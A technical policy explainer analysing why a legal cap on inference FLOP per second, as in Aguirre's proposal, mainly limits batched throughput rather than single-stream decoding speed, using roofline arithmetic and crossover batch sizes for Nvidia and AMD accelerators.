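# Why a cap on inference FLOP per second limits batched throughput more than the speed of a single stream

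## Inference caps and how a language model generates text

An inference cap is a legal limit on how fast an AI system may compute while it runs. Inference means using a finished model to produce output, while training is the earlier computation that creates the model. Proposals express the cap in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation (a FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication. A cap could slow each AI agent down, giving people more time to follow what it is doing and step in, or it could leave each agent as fast as before and reduce how many can run at once. The effect depends on how language models generate text and on what limits the speed of the chips that run them.

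In October 2026, Newton (2026) reported in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that several speakers at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, had raised the idea of limiting how intelligent future systems may become, but had offered few details. Newton mentions possible restrictions on how much compute a system may use and how many copies of itself it may run. He also notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Newton says any such restriction would need means of enforcement that do not yet exist. A limit on compute may mostly limit the number of copies and do rather little to limit speed.

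### Aguirre's two limits

The main concrete proposal for a rate limit comes from Chapter 8 of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. He wants to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in every domain. He proposes that the countries hosting AI systems impose hard limits of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute that goes into any model's output, including training, and 10²⁰ FLOP/s on the rate at which a model runs. He describes both as starting values, "adjustable as appropriate".

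Developers would have to tell a regulator the total FLOP and speed of every model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, both well below the hard limits. Aguirre estimates that 10¹⁸ FLOP/s corresponds to about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips doing inference, or about 100 of the newer B200s, which would cost about $5 million. By the same arithmetic, the hard limit on speed corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. Keep The Future Human's *Appendixes* give an example of how the scheme might work. Any high-speed cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing, and nobody could train or deploy a model that exceeded either hard limit until an international agreement lifted the cap.

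Aguirre's reasons for regulating computation, even though the worry is about capability, are largely practical. Software is easy to copy across borders, whereas advanced chips are scarce, expensive and made by a handful of firms. Regulators can count and audit computation with little ambiguity if they have good rules for doing so. He concedes that total computation is a "very imperfect" proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and that better algorithms may force the limits down or make them irrelevant. He still wants the limits as a backstop behind liability rules and safety regulation.

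This reasoning supports the limit on total compute better than the limit on the rate. A model's total training compute tends to track its ability, but it is less obvious what FLOP per second tracks. Aguirre thinks the two limits together would probably prevent runaway superintelligence, and he seems to want the rate limit to hold down speed. He lists a "speed limit" among the tools that hardware makes possible, and it would stop a model from running faster than a governor allows. His full essay, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, first published in 2024 and much expanded in 2025, describes superintelligence as, at the very least, a great many AI systems that each run at 100 times human speed. He also names the inference rate as the factor that would hold back groups of AI systems as they improve how they work together. He writes that one can run an AI faster "just by scaling computing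 power". If that were true without qualification, a cap on computing power would be a cap on speed.

In the 2024 version, Aguirre set the training limit at 10²⁵ FLOP and called for extra verification of clusters capable of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The 2025 version raised both numbers a hundredfold. They appear not to have changed since then, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, still gave the 2025 figures in July 2026. Only two of the eight proposals in its comparison table, Aguirre's and one by Andrea Miotti, prohibit anything above a threshold in FLOP/s. Miotti's threshold is 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a tenth of Aguirre's, with regulation starting at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

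### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers fixed by training that determine how the model turns input into output. Its input and output text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a token, a chip runs the input through the model's layers in order, multiplying by each layer's weights and adding up the results. One run through all the layers is called a pass.

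The memory a model's weights occupy depends on their precision, the number of bits used to store each one. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights. At 16 bits, or two bytes, each, they take up 140 gigabytes, according to Patel and Singh's 2026 review, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. Engineers can often compress weights to four bits with little loss of accuracy, which would reduce the total to 35 gigabytes. Many chips also do arithmetic faster at lower precision, so a limit in FLOP/s means little without a stated precision. Aguirre, who notes that chip performance can vary tenfold with precision and design, suggests 16-bit operations as the standard.

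Inference has two phases, which load the hardware very differently. In the first, prefill, the model processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens already exist, so the chip can handle them together in one pass and use each weight it fetches from memory on hundreds or thousands of tokens. In the second, decoding, the model generates the answer, ordinarily one token per pass. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the system picks one, and that token becomes part of the input to the next pass. Each pass therefore has to wait for the one before it. Extra hardware can shorten each pass, up to a point, but it cannot run successive passes at the same time. An agent that reasons at length before it acts runs thousands of these passes in sequence.

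Decoding would be far more laborious if the model had to process the whole text afresh for every new token. In the attention step of each layer, the model compares the newest token with all earlier ones, using two sets of numbers for each earlier token that engineers call keys and values. These do not change once the model has computed them, so the system stores them in what is known as the KV cache and reads them back on every pass. At 16-bit precision the size of the cache for one sequence is

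2 × L × h × d × n × 2 bytes,

where L is the number of layers, h the number of key-value heads (parallel units of the attention step) in each layer, d the length of the key or value that each head stores for one token, and n the number of tokens so far. The first 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values, and the last because each number takes two bytes. For Llama 3 70B the formula gives 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at 128,000.

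Patel and Singh argue that the cache limits how fast a system can generate text more than the size of the model does. This seems overstated for a single short sequence, whose 1.3-gigabyte cache is less than one percent of the size of the 140 gigabytes of weights that the chip must read on the same pass. The claim is much more plausible when sequences are very long, or when many run side by side, since each has its own cache.

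A stream is a sequence being generated, such as one agent's reasoning. Providers normally advance a group of streams together, generating one token for each per pass, instead of finishing one stream before starting another. The number of streams in the group is the batch size. The chip fetches each weight once per pass and applies it to the latest token of every stream in the batch.

### Arithmetic and memory bandwidth

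Batching helps because a chip has two separate limits: its peak FLOP/s, the most arithmetic it can do in a second, and its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can move per second from memory to the arithmetic units. The weights of a large model usually sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor, and each pass has to move them to the arithmetic units. Moving data also uses a lot of energy. Patel and Singh put the energy needed to fetch 64 bits from memory outside the chip at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for a floating-point operation on them.

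When a chip decodes a single stream, it fetches each weight from memory and uses it for only one multiplication and one addition per token. The arithmetic units finish almost at once and then wait for more data. The wait is longer when the ratio of the chip's peak FLOP/s to its memory bandwidth is higher, and that ratio is high on current chips. During prefill, however, the chip uses each weight for so many tokens that arithmetic takes longer than reading memory.

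Suppose an idealised machine holds Llama 3 70B at 16 bits and reads memory at 7 terabytes per second. Ignoring the KV cache, it reads the 140 gigabytes of weights in 20 milliseconds, so its single-stream speed is 50 tokens per second. If the machine runs ten streams together, it still reads the weights only once per pass. As long as it can do the extra arithmetic within the same 20 milliseconds, each stream still advances at 50 tokens per second, and the batched throughput, which is the sum over all streams, rises from 50 to 500 tokens per second.

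Suppose also that the arithmetic units can keep up with at most 100 streams, for a total of 5,000 tokens per second. A law then halves the arithmetic the machine may do per second but leaves its memory bandwidth unchanged. The operator can now run only 50 streams at full speed, so throughput falls to 2,500 tokens per second, but each of those streams still generates 50 tokens per second. To slow a machine running a single stream, the law would have to cut the permitted arithmetic below one hundredth of the original peak.

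Aguirre's estimate of how much computation an agent needs obscures this point somewhat. He assumes that OpenAI's GPT-4 uses 560 trillion FLOP per token and that human thought runs at about seven tokens per second, which gives him roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for one AI at human speed. The first number cannot be right. Generating a token takes about two FLOP for each weight the model uses, and Patel and Singh list GPT-4's reported size as about 1.8 trillion weights, so even using all of them would take fewer than 4 trillion FLOP per token. The leaked document Aguirre relied on probably has trillions where it should have billions. At 560 billion FLOP per token, one stream at human pace needs about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, a thousandth of what the original figure implies.

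A limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is millions of times what one agent needs to run at human pace. The cap alone would allow a developer to run millions of agents at that pace, or one agent that thinks millions of times faster than a person. The hardware rules out the second option, because the time needed to read the weights would limit a single stream's speed long before it reached the cap.

In ordinary decoding, a cap on FLOP/s first reduces how many streams can run together, and therefore the batched throughput. It slows a single stream only if it is set below the small number of FLOP/s that one stream needs to run at full speed.

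Both statements assume that the model writes one token per pass, that its weights sit in HBM and that its context is of moderate length. Speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens with little compute and checks them in one pass of the full model, uses more arithmetic to make one stream faster. Chips that keep the weights in SRAM, the small and very fast memory on the processor itself, lose far less time to fetching data. Long prompts make prefill a larger part of the work, and a tight cap does delay prefill. The effect of a cap also depends on whether the law counts the arithmetic a system performs or the peak rate of the hardware it occupies, on how many users the count covers, and on how the cap is enforced. Aguirre suggests that regulators could begin by restricting how many chips may exchange data at high speed. A model confined to fewer chips loses memory bandwidth along with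 arithmetic, which would slow every stream.

An agent can also use several streams at once. Some systems generate several solutions to a problem and use more copies of the model to check them. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in the ARC-AGI test. Competent people solve these puzzles in 10 to 100 seconds, so by his estimate matching their pace would take around 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the level of his proposed cap. If a system reaches that rate by running many attempts at once, limiting the number of streams would delay its answer, even though each attempt ran as fast as before.

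## Why one stream leaves most of the arithmetic idle

Either arithmetic or data movement can limit a chip's speed, and a cap on arithmetic slows the chip only when arithmetic is the limit. Engineers tell the two cases apart with the roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009) introduced in *Roofline* for programmers of early multicore processors. Applied to a language model generating text, the roofline model gives a formula for the time each token takes, which can be used to calculate how far the permitted FLOP/s must fall before a single stream slows down.

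### The roofline model

The model starts from a program's arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP it performs for each byte it moves from main memory. Suppose a program performs I FLOP per byte and the memory delivers B bytes per second. The memory then supplies enough data for B × I FLOP/s and no more, however fast the arithmetic units are. If the chip's peak is C FLOP/s, the program can reach at most

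attainable FLOP/s = min(C, B × I).

Plotted against intensity, this limit rises in a straight line until it reaches C, then stays flat. It flattens at the ridge point, where I = C/B. A program with intensity below that point gains no speed from extra arithmetic capacity, while a program above it gains none from extra bandwidth.

Williams and colleagues illustrate this with two AMD server processors, the Opteron X2 and its successor, the X4. The two share a socket and so have the same peak memory bandwidth, but the X4 has slightly more than four times the peak FLOP/s. The ridge point therefore rose from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOP per byte, and a program with an intensity below 1 gained nothing from the upgrade. A cap on FLOP/s reverses this change, so if a regulator cut the X4's peak to a quarter, a program that performs half a FLOP per byte would take exactly as long as before.

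Such programs were common even then. The median intensity across the paper's four scientific workloads and four computers was 0.60 FLOP per byte. The ridge point is much further to the right on newer chips. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Nvidia's H100 has higher peak FLOP/s and bandwidth than the A100, but also a higher ratio of FLOP/s to bandwidth, so more of decoding is limited by memory bandwidth.

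### The time of one decoding step

*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) starts from the simplest case, a dense model running on a single chip with short texts. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. Let N be the number of weights, p the number of bytes per weight, and b the batch size. Each decoding step is a single pass that adds one token to every stream, and it involves two jobs.

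The chip has to read all pN bytes of weights from memory, which takes pN/B seconds. This time does not depend on the batch size because all the streams share one reading.

Each token also requires two FLOP of arithmetic per weight, or 2N in total. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) uses the same count, which leaves out the multiplications in the attention step because they add comparatively little in a large model. For b streams, the arithmetic takes 2Nb/C seconds.

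The two jobs can run at the same time. A pass works through the weights matrix by matrix, so the memory system can fetch the next block while the arithmetic units are still busy with the last one. Whichever job is slower sets the pace, and the time for the step is

T = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C).

For short texts, the formula can treat the weights as the only memory traffic. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, shows why with one of the matrix multiplications that make up most of a pass. Each of the b streams contributes a list of D numbers, and the chip multiplies these lists by a weight matrix with D rows and F columns, which takes 2bDF FLOP. The chip moves p(bD + DF + bF) bytes for the inputs, weights and outputs. In a large model, D and F are often above 10,000, while b is rarely above 500, so the weights account for nearly all the traffic.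 With D and F both at 10,000 and 100 streams, the inputs and outputs add 2 percent to the weight traffic.

The arithmetic intensity of decoding is therefore about 2b/p. One stream gives 2 FLOP per byte with 8-bit weights and 1 with 16-bit weights, both far below the ridge point of a modern chip. Each additional stream raises the intensity by the same amount, bringing it closer to the ridge point.

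### The crossover batch size

The two jobs take equally long when pN/B = 2Nb/C. Solving for b gives what Erdil calls b*, the crossover batch size:

b* = pC/(2B).

Because the number of weights cancels out, a larger dense model becomes arithmetic-limited at the same batch size as a small one, although each step takes longer. That batch size does depend on precision. If a chip stores weights in 8 bits but does its arithmetic at 16 bits, where its peak is typically half its 8-bit peak, the crossover comes at half as many streams.

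Below b*, a step lasts pN/B seconds however many streams are in the batch. Adding streams therefore doesn't change latency, the wait for each new token, and batched throughput, b/T, grows in proportion to b. Above b*, a step lasts 2Nb/C seconds. Dividing b by that time gives a throughput of C/(2N) whatever the batch size, so adding streams slows all of them without producing more text in total. Erdil concludes that an operator with plenty of requests should run b* of them on each machine and send the rest to other machines.

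This gives two separate ceilings:

- The fastest a single stream can run is B/(pN) tokens per second, as long as b* is at least 1.
- The most the chip can produce over all streams is C/(2N) tokens per second.

Memory bandwidth appears only in the limit on a single stream's speed, and FLOP/s only in the limit on the whole chip's throughput. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates both limits for a 7-billion-weight model on an A100 and gets about 145 tokens per second for one session, against on the order of 10,000 for the whole chip. For the same reason, SemiAnalysis' *Memory bound vs compute bound* says that a chip with modest FLOP/s but fast memory can win at interactive use, where each user waits for the next token. A law that lowers FLOP/s but leaves bandwidth alone pushes chips toward that design.

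### A tenfold cut on an H100

Suppose a dense model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each runs on one H100. NVIDIA lists the chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and 3,958 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) of 8-bit arithmetic. The last figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips weights that are zero. The rates without sparsity are half as high, according to a footnote to an early H100 datasheet from NVIDIA (2024), so the peak for an ordinary dense model is 1,979 TFLOP/s.

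For each token, the chip needs about 21 milliseconds to read the 70 gigabytes of weights. One stream's arithmetic for that token is 140 billion FLOP, which the chip can do in about 0.07 milliseconds. A lone stream therefore runs at about 48 tokens per second and uses roughly a third of one percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity. That speed is close to the slowest memory-limited speed possible on this chip. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a plain-language summary of Erdil's paper, calculates that reading an H100's entire memory takes 24 milliseconds, which gives 42 tokens per second. A smaller model would run faster because the chip would have less to read.

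The crossover batch size is 1,979 ÷ (2 × 3.35), or about 295 streams. At that size each stream still runs at 48 tokens per second, and the chip produces about 14,100 tokens per second in total.

Suppose a law cuts the permitted rate tenfold, to 198 TFLOP/s. Reading the weights still takes 21 milliseconds. One stream's arithmetic takes ten times as long as before, but that is still only 0.7 milliseconds, so a single stream stays at 48 tokens per second. The crossover falls to about 29 streams and the maximum throughput to about 1,410 tokens per second.

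| Streams in the batch | Speed of each, full rate | Total, full rate | Speed of each, after the cut | Total, after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 29 | 48 | 1,390 | 48 | 1,390 |
| 100 | 48 | 4,790 | 14 | 1,410 |
| 295 | 48 | 14,100 | 4.8 | 1,410 |
| 590 | 24 | 14,100 | 2.4 | 1,410 |

All speeds and totals are in tokens per second.

The lower rows show that the cut can slow individual streams if the operator keeps the batch large. With 295 streams running, each would drop to 4.8 tokens per second. But 29 fast streams produce almost the same total, so an operator who values speed can shrink the batch with little loss of total throughput. The cap limits total tokens per second, and the operator chooses how to divide them among streams, up to the 48 tokens per second per stream that the memory allows. A cap would therefore make agents think slowly enough for people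 to follow if a developer insisted on running as many as possible, but it would hardly slow them if the developer wanted only a few fast ones.

After a hundredfold cut, the chip can still run two streams at full speed. The arithmetic for one stream doesn't take as long as reading the weights until the cap has fallen about 295-fold, to 6.7 TFLOP/s. Below that, the stream slows in proportion to the cap, so a thousandfold cut would leave it at about 14 tokens per second.

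In general, a lone stream slows down once 2N/C exceeds pN/B, which happens when C drops below 2B/p, the chip's original peak divided by b*. **A cap therefore slows a single stream only after it has cut the permitted FLOP/s by a factor of about b\*.** Model size cancels out here too. Any dense 8-bit model that fits on an H100 needs the same 6.7 TFLOP/s to run one stream at full speed, because a larger model does more arithmetic per token but produces proportionally fewer tokens per second.

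### Slower clocks on real chips

Engineers can approximate this cut on a real chip by lowering the processor's clock while keeping the memory at normal speed. Ma, Afzal and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026), using five models of about 4 billion weights on an H200, a relative of the H100 with faster memory. They lowered the clock from 1,980 to 780 megahertz, which cut peak arithmetic by about 60 percent. With outputs of around 1,000 tokens and batches of up to 32 streams, throughput generally fell by about 1 percent or less. The worst loss was 4 percent, for one model at a batch of 32.

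The formula predicts no loss here, since even at the lower clock the crossover is around 80 streams, well above the largest batch. However, the experiment doesn't isolate memory as the cause. Ma and colleagues used a software mode in which the chip often sits idle while the host computer launches the next operation, and at the normal clock it was running an operation less than half the time. Some of the extra time each operation took at the lower clock was therefore time the chip would otherwise have spent idle. At 390 megahertz, two of the five models lost speed even with a single stream, sooner than the formula implies. A slower clock probably also delays the parts of the processor that request data from memory, so it can slow the chip more than a limit on arithmetic alone would.

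*Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) reports that clock speed had no effect on decoding time above 400 megahertz, while at 400 and below, arithmetic limited decoding speed. Prefill time depended strongly on clock speed both above and below that threshold.

The other half of the prediction concerns batch size. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) timed decoding on an H100 with two small models that run the same block of layers several times for each token. The time per run through that block stayed nearly constant for small batches, then rose roughly linearly. With contexts of 128 tokens, the paper puts the change at about 140 streams for one model and 80 for the other. The ideal figure for its 16-bit setup is again 295, because p doubles and C halves. In practice, then, a cap may start to slow a single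 stream once it cuts FLOP per second by a factor closer to 100 than 300.

Schwethelm and colleagues measured the batch size at which the work that grows with the batch starts to take more time than reading the weights. For one of the models, this crossover drops to single digits at contexts of 8,192 tokens. At long contexts, most of that growing time goes to reading KV caches, which is also memory traffic, so the low crossover does not mean that arithmetic becomes scarce at such small batches.

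### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that memory reads and arithmetic overlap completely. How To Scale Your Model calls this unrealistic because the software that schedules the work is imperfect. The assumption makes little difference for a single stream. With no overlap, a step would take the sum of the two times, and the tenfold cut would lengthen the H100's step by 3 percent, from 20.97 to 21.60 milliseconds. The assumption matters more near the crossover, where the two times are equal and having no overlap would double the step time.

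The formula also uses the rates on the specification sheet, so 48 tokens per second is an upper bound. *EfficientRollout* (2026) keeps the same maximum but uses the effective rates that a system reaches in practice, which can be much lower. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured a 7-billion-weight model on an H100 at only 27 percent of its ideal memory-limited speed, partly because launching each operation takes time. Such delays strengthen the argument about caps, because a stream that spends more of each step waiting needs even fewer FLOP/s.

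Padding can reduce this margin. The fast matrix units on these chips process streams in groups of eight, and when there is only one, they fill the rest of the group with useless work. Ma and colleagues therefore counted about 8 FLOP per byte for single-stream decoding with 16-bit weights, of which only 1 is useful. If the same padding applied in the H100 example, a single stream's arithmetic would take about 0.57 milliseconds, and a cap on the matrix units would start to slow the stream only after cutting their throughput about 37-fold. That margin is still large, but much smaller than 295-fold.

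Short contexts are a strong assumption because KV caches take up memory as well as time to read. In the example, the weights leave 10 gigabytes of the H100's memory free. Finn calculates in *How fast can an LLM go?* that each token takes up about 164 kilobytes of cache in a Llama-type model of this size at 8 bits. With 295 streams, each would have room for only about 200 tokens. At 2,000 tokens each, about 30 streams would fit, and the tenfold cut would reduce throughput by almost nothing either, because so few streams could not have used the lost arithmetic anyway. Operators get around this by spreading a model over several chips, which frees memory for caches.

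Using several chips divides both the reading and the arithmetic among them, so the crossover stays where it was, but it adds network delay to every step. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the bytes a chip reads and the arithmetic it does are no longer simply related. The formula also assumes one token per stream per pass. With speculative decoding, a stream's arithmetic per pass grows with the number of guessed tokens, so the stream needs correspondingly more FLOP/s to stay at full speed.

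## The crossover batch size on current accelerators

For recent data-centre chips from Nvidia and AMD, the formula b* = pC/(2B) gives a crossover of between about 150 and 470 streams when a dense model uses the same precision for its weights and its arithmetic. The H100's crossover of about 295 streams is within this range. By this formula, a cap would have to cut a chip's FLOP/s more than a hundredfold before it slowed a single stream. Measurements on real chips suggest smaller margins, partly because current software wastes much of the arithmetic it performs at small batch sizes.

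### A full calculation for Nvidia's Rubin

NVIDIA rates its newest chip, the Rubin GPU, at 50 PFLOP/s (quadrillion FLOP/s) for 4-bit inference. A footnote marks this as a sparse rating, which an ordinary dense model cannot reach. The dense rating is 35 PFLOP/s, which Nvidia lists under training. The memory delivers 19.2 terabytes per second, so the ridge point is

C/B = (35 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (19.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1,823 FLOP per byte.

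A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, so the crossover batch size is

b* = pC/(2B) = (0.5 × 35 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (2 × 19.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 456 streams.

Comparing the time to read the weights with the time to do the arithmetic gives the same crossover batch size. A dense model with 100 billion weights takes up 50 gigabytes at 4 bits, which the chip reads in 2.6 milliseconds. One token needs 200 billion FLOP, which takes about 5.7 microseconds, so the chip can do the arithmetic for 456 tokens in the time it takes to read the weights.

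Using the sparse rating would have given 651 streams, 43 percent too many. Halving the sparse rating gives the dense rating for the H100, but not for Rubin, whose sparse 4-bit rating is only 1.4 times its dense one.

### Nvidia and AMD chips compared

The H100 and Rubin figures below come from Nvidia's product pages. For the B200 and B300, the 8-bit, 4-bit and bandwidth figures come from an Nvidia article on Blackwell Ultra, the B300's architecture. The 16-bit figure is Lockwood's for the GB300, a version of the B300. The B200 and B300 have the same 16-bit rating on Nvidia's eight-chip boards. The H200 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. The A100 figures come from *Comparing NVIDIA Tensor Core GPUs*, by the hardware vendor Exxact, with the sparse rating halved.

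The FLOP/s figures for AMD's MI455X, launched in July 2026, come from its specifications. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* describes the 4-bit rating as dense. The bandwidth comes from a white paper in which AMD also says the chip has four times the peak 4-bit and 8-bit FLOP/s of the older MI355X, and up to twice as much in other formats. The MI355X row is derived from those ratios.

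| Chip | Dense peak, TFLOP/s (16 / 8 / 4 bits) | Bandwidth, TB/s | Ridge point, FLOP per byte (16 / 8 / 4 bits) | b*, streams (16 / 8 / 4 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 / – / – | 2.0 | 156 / – / – | 156 / – / – |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 / 1,979 / – | 3.35 | 295 / 591 / – | 295 / 295 / – |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 / 1,979 / – | 4.8 | 206 / 412 / – | 206 / 206 / – |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,500 / 5,000 / 10,000 | 8.0 | 313 / 625 / 1,250 | 313 / 313 / 313 |
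| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 / 5,000 / 15,000 | 8.0 | 313 / 625 / 1,875 | 313 / 313 / 469 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 / 17,500 / 35,000 | 19.2 | 208 / 911 / 1,823 | 208 / 456 / 456 |
| AMD MI355X | 2,500 / 5,025 / 10,075 | 8.0 | 313 / 628 / 1,259 | 313 / 314 / 315 |
| AMD MI455X | 5,000 / 20,100 / 40,300 | 23.3 | 215 / 863 / 1,730 | 215 / 431 / 432 |

The b* column assumes the weights have the same precision as the arithmetic. A dash means the chip has no floating-point mode at that precision. Accelerators from Google, Amazon and Huawei, such as Google's Ironwood and Amazon's Trainium3, may have different crossovers.

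Blackwell ratings vary somewhat by product. On NVIDIA's eight-chip boards, each B200 has 4,500 TFLOP/s of dense 8-bit arithmetic, and Exxact lists its bandwidth as 7.7 terabytes per second. Its crossover is therefore 292, almost the same as the H100's. Each B300 on such a board has 13,500 TFLOP/s at 4 bits, and an NVIDIA datasheet lists a combined bandwidth of 62 terabytes per second for eight of them, so the 4-bit crossover is about 435 instead of 469.

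### How precision changes b*

Halving the number of bits in each weight halves the bytes the chip has to read. If the chip also does its arithmetic at the lower precision, and this doubles its FLOP/s, the arithmetic time also halves and b* stays the same. The H100 therefore has a crossover of 295 at both 16 and 8 bits, and the B200 stays at 313 from 16 bits down to 4. The B200's ridge point quadruples over that range, but a cap still can't remove a larger fraction of the chip's FLOP/s before it slows a single stream, because each byte holds four times as many weights and so needs four times as much arithmetic.

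Many operators compress only the weights, because activations, the intermediate values that the model multiplies by its weights, are harder to compress. According to Patel and Singh, some activations in models above roughly 6.7 billion parameters are about a hundred times larger than the rest, so simple rounding to 8 bits seriously degrades the model. With only the weights compressed, the chip can read them at 4 bits, expand them and multiply at 16 bits. This reduces p from 2 bytes to 0.5 and leaves C unchanged, so b* falls to a quarter of its previous value.

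SemiAnalysis lists 4-bit weights as one of the two usual formats on the H200, which has no 4-bit arithmetic. If the chip multiplies at 16 bits, its crossover batch size drops from 206 to about 52. For a model with 70 billion weights, the ideal time to read them falls from 29 milliseconds to 7.3, and single-stream speed rises from 34 to 137 tokens per second. The stream then needs 19 TFLOP/s, four times as much as before. A cap would start to slow the stream once it cut the chip's FLOP per second 52-fold, and the stream would still be four times as fast there as with the uncompressed model.

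The B300 instead raises the 4-bit b* by 50 percent, because it has 50 percent more 4-bit FLOP/s than the B200 and the same bandwidth. Nvidia says the extra arithmetic allows more concurrent model instances and faster responses. The first claim follows from the formula. The second may hold for reading prompts or for large batches, but a single stream with a short context gains nothing, because the B300 reads the weights no faster. Likewise, a cap that removed a third of the B300's 4-bit FLOP/s would reduce it to the B200's rate without slowing such a stream.

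Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, stores an extra 8-bit scale factor for every 16 weights, so each weight takes up about 4.5 bits. Nvidia accordingly says the format cuts storage about 1.8-fold compared with 8-bit weights. The extra half bit raises the crossover batch size b* by an eighth, to about 527 on the B300 and 513 on Rubin.

### The trend across generations

The crossover nearly doubled from 156 on the A100 to 295 on the H100. The H200 has the same FLOP/s as the H100 but 43 percent more bandwidth, which lowers the crossover to 206 and makes a single stream up to 43 percent faster. The B200 has roughly two and a half times both the FLOP/s and the bandwidth of the H100, so its crossover is close to the H100's.

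The newest chips raise the crossover batch size again at low precision. Rubin has 3.5 times the B200's 8-bit FLOP/s but 2.4 times its bandwidth, and its crossover is 456. AMD's MI455X has four times the 8-bit FLOP/s of its predecessor and 2.9 times the bandwidth, which raises b* from 314 to 431. At 16 bits, the crossover fell for both makers because bandwidth grew faster than FLOP/s. A developer who uses only 16 bits has a smaller margin on Rubin than on the H100.

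The higher the crossover batch size b* is, the lower a cap can be before it slows a single stream. An A100 running a 16-bit model can lose 99.4 percent of its FLOP/s before that happens, and Rubin running an 8-bit or 4-bit model can lose 99.8 percent.

A chip's crossover can rise because its bandwidth falls, even if its arithmetic stays the same. Nvidia first announced Rubin with 22 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and its page for eight-chip boards still lists that number. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported at the end of October that the company had lowered its targets. According to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, the bandwidth fell to 19.2 terabytes per second and the arithmetic ratings stayed the same. That raised b* from 398 to 456 and slowed an ideal single stream by 13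 percent. PCWPlus reports a deeper cut for the eight-chip boards, from 176 to 130 terabytes per second in total. If each chip on those boards keeps its 8-bit rating, the crossover is about 538.

If a law sets a fixed number of FLOP/s per chip instead of a percentage cut, faster memory brings the cap closer to the level at which it slows a single stream, even while b* rises. A single stream needs 2B/p FLOP/s, which grows with bandwidth and does not depend on the chip's peak. For an 8-bit model, this rises from 6.7 TFLOP/s on an H100 to 38.4 on Rubin. A cap of 100 TFLOP/s per chip would allow about 15 full-speed streams on the H100 but only two on Rubin, although each Rubin stream would run almost six times as fast.

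### Measured crossovers on Hopper chips

*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, September 2026) gives much lower crossovers than the table. The team used an H100 NVL, an H100 variant with 94 gigabytes of memory, 835 TFLOP/s of dense 16-bit arithmetic and 3.9 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Its ridge point is 214 FLOP per byte, and with 16-bit weights b* is also 214.

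They ran three dense models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights and one mixture-of-experts model on common serving software, and read the chip's hardware counters for each type of layer. The main decoding tests used batches of one to eight streams and contexts of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Memory was clearly the main constraint. In the dense layers, waiting for data accounted for 70 to 84 percent of the delays that kept the chip from issuing its next instruction. A shortage of arithmetic capacity was never among the three largest causes.

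Siavashi and colleagues defined the crossover as the batch size at which the ratio of arithmetic utilization to memory utilization reaches 1, with each measured as a percentage of its own peak. None of the dense layers reached it with eight or fewer streams. Their ratios were between 0.12 and 0.26, and linear extrapolation gave crossovers of about 25 to 49 streams, depending on the layer.

In an ideal system this ratio would equal b/b*, so with eight streams it would be 8/214, or about 0.04. The measured ratios are higher largely because the chip's counters include wasted arithmetic, while the formula for b* counts only useful FLOP. The waste comes from the padding that Ma and colleagues allowed for, but Hopper's fast 16-bit instructions process 64 rows at a time, one per stream, instead of eight. In one layer of the 8-billion-weight model, the chip was using 6.9 percent of its arithmetic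 capacity, judging by its counters, but useful arithmetic came to only 0.11 percent.

Padding also makes the straight-line extrapolation doubtful. One stream and 64 streams need the same number of 64-row instructions, so matrix arithmetic should not grow in proportion to the batch over that range. The paper calls the extrapolation "a diagnostic, not a predictor".

Siavashi and colleagues tested for the crossover with batches of 32. In the 14-billion-weight model, the arithmetic units were about 12 percent busy with one stream and 72 percent busy with 32, while the memory was 36 percent busy, so by their measure the dense layers had crossed over. The setup is puzzling because, by the paper's own formula, 32 separate caches of 16,384 tokens would take up about 86 gigabytes, which cannot fit beside this model's weights unless the streams share cached text. The 8-billion-weight model reached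 52 percent, which they count as approaching the crossover without reaching it.

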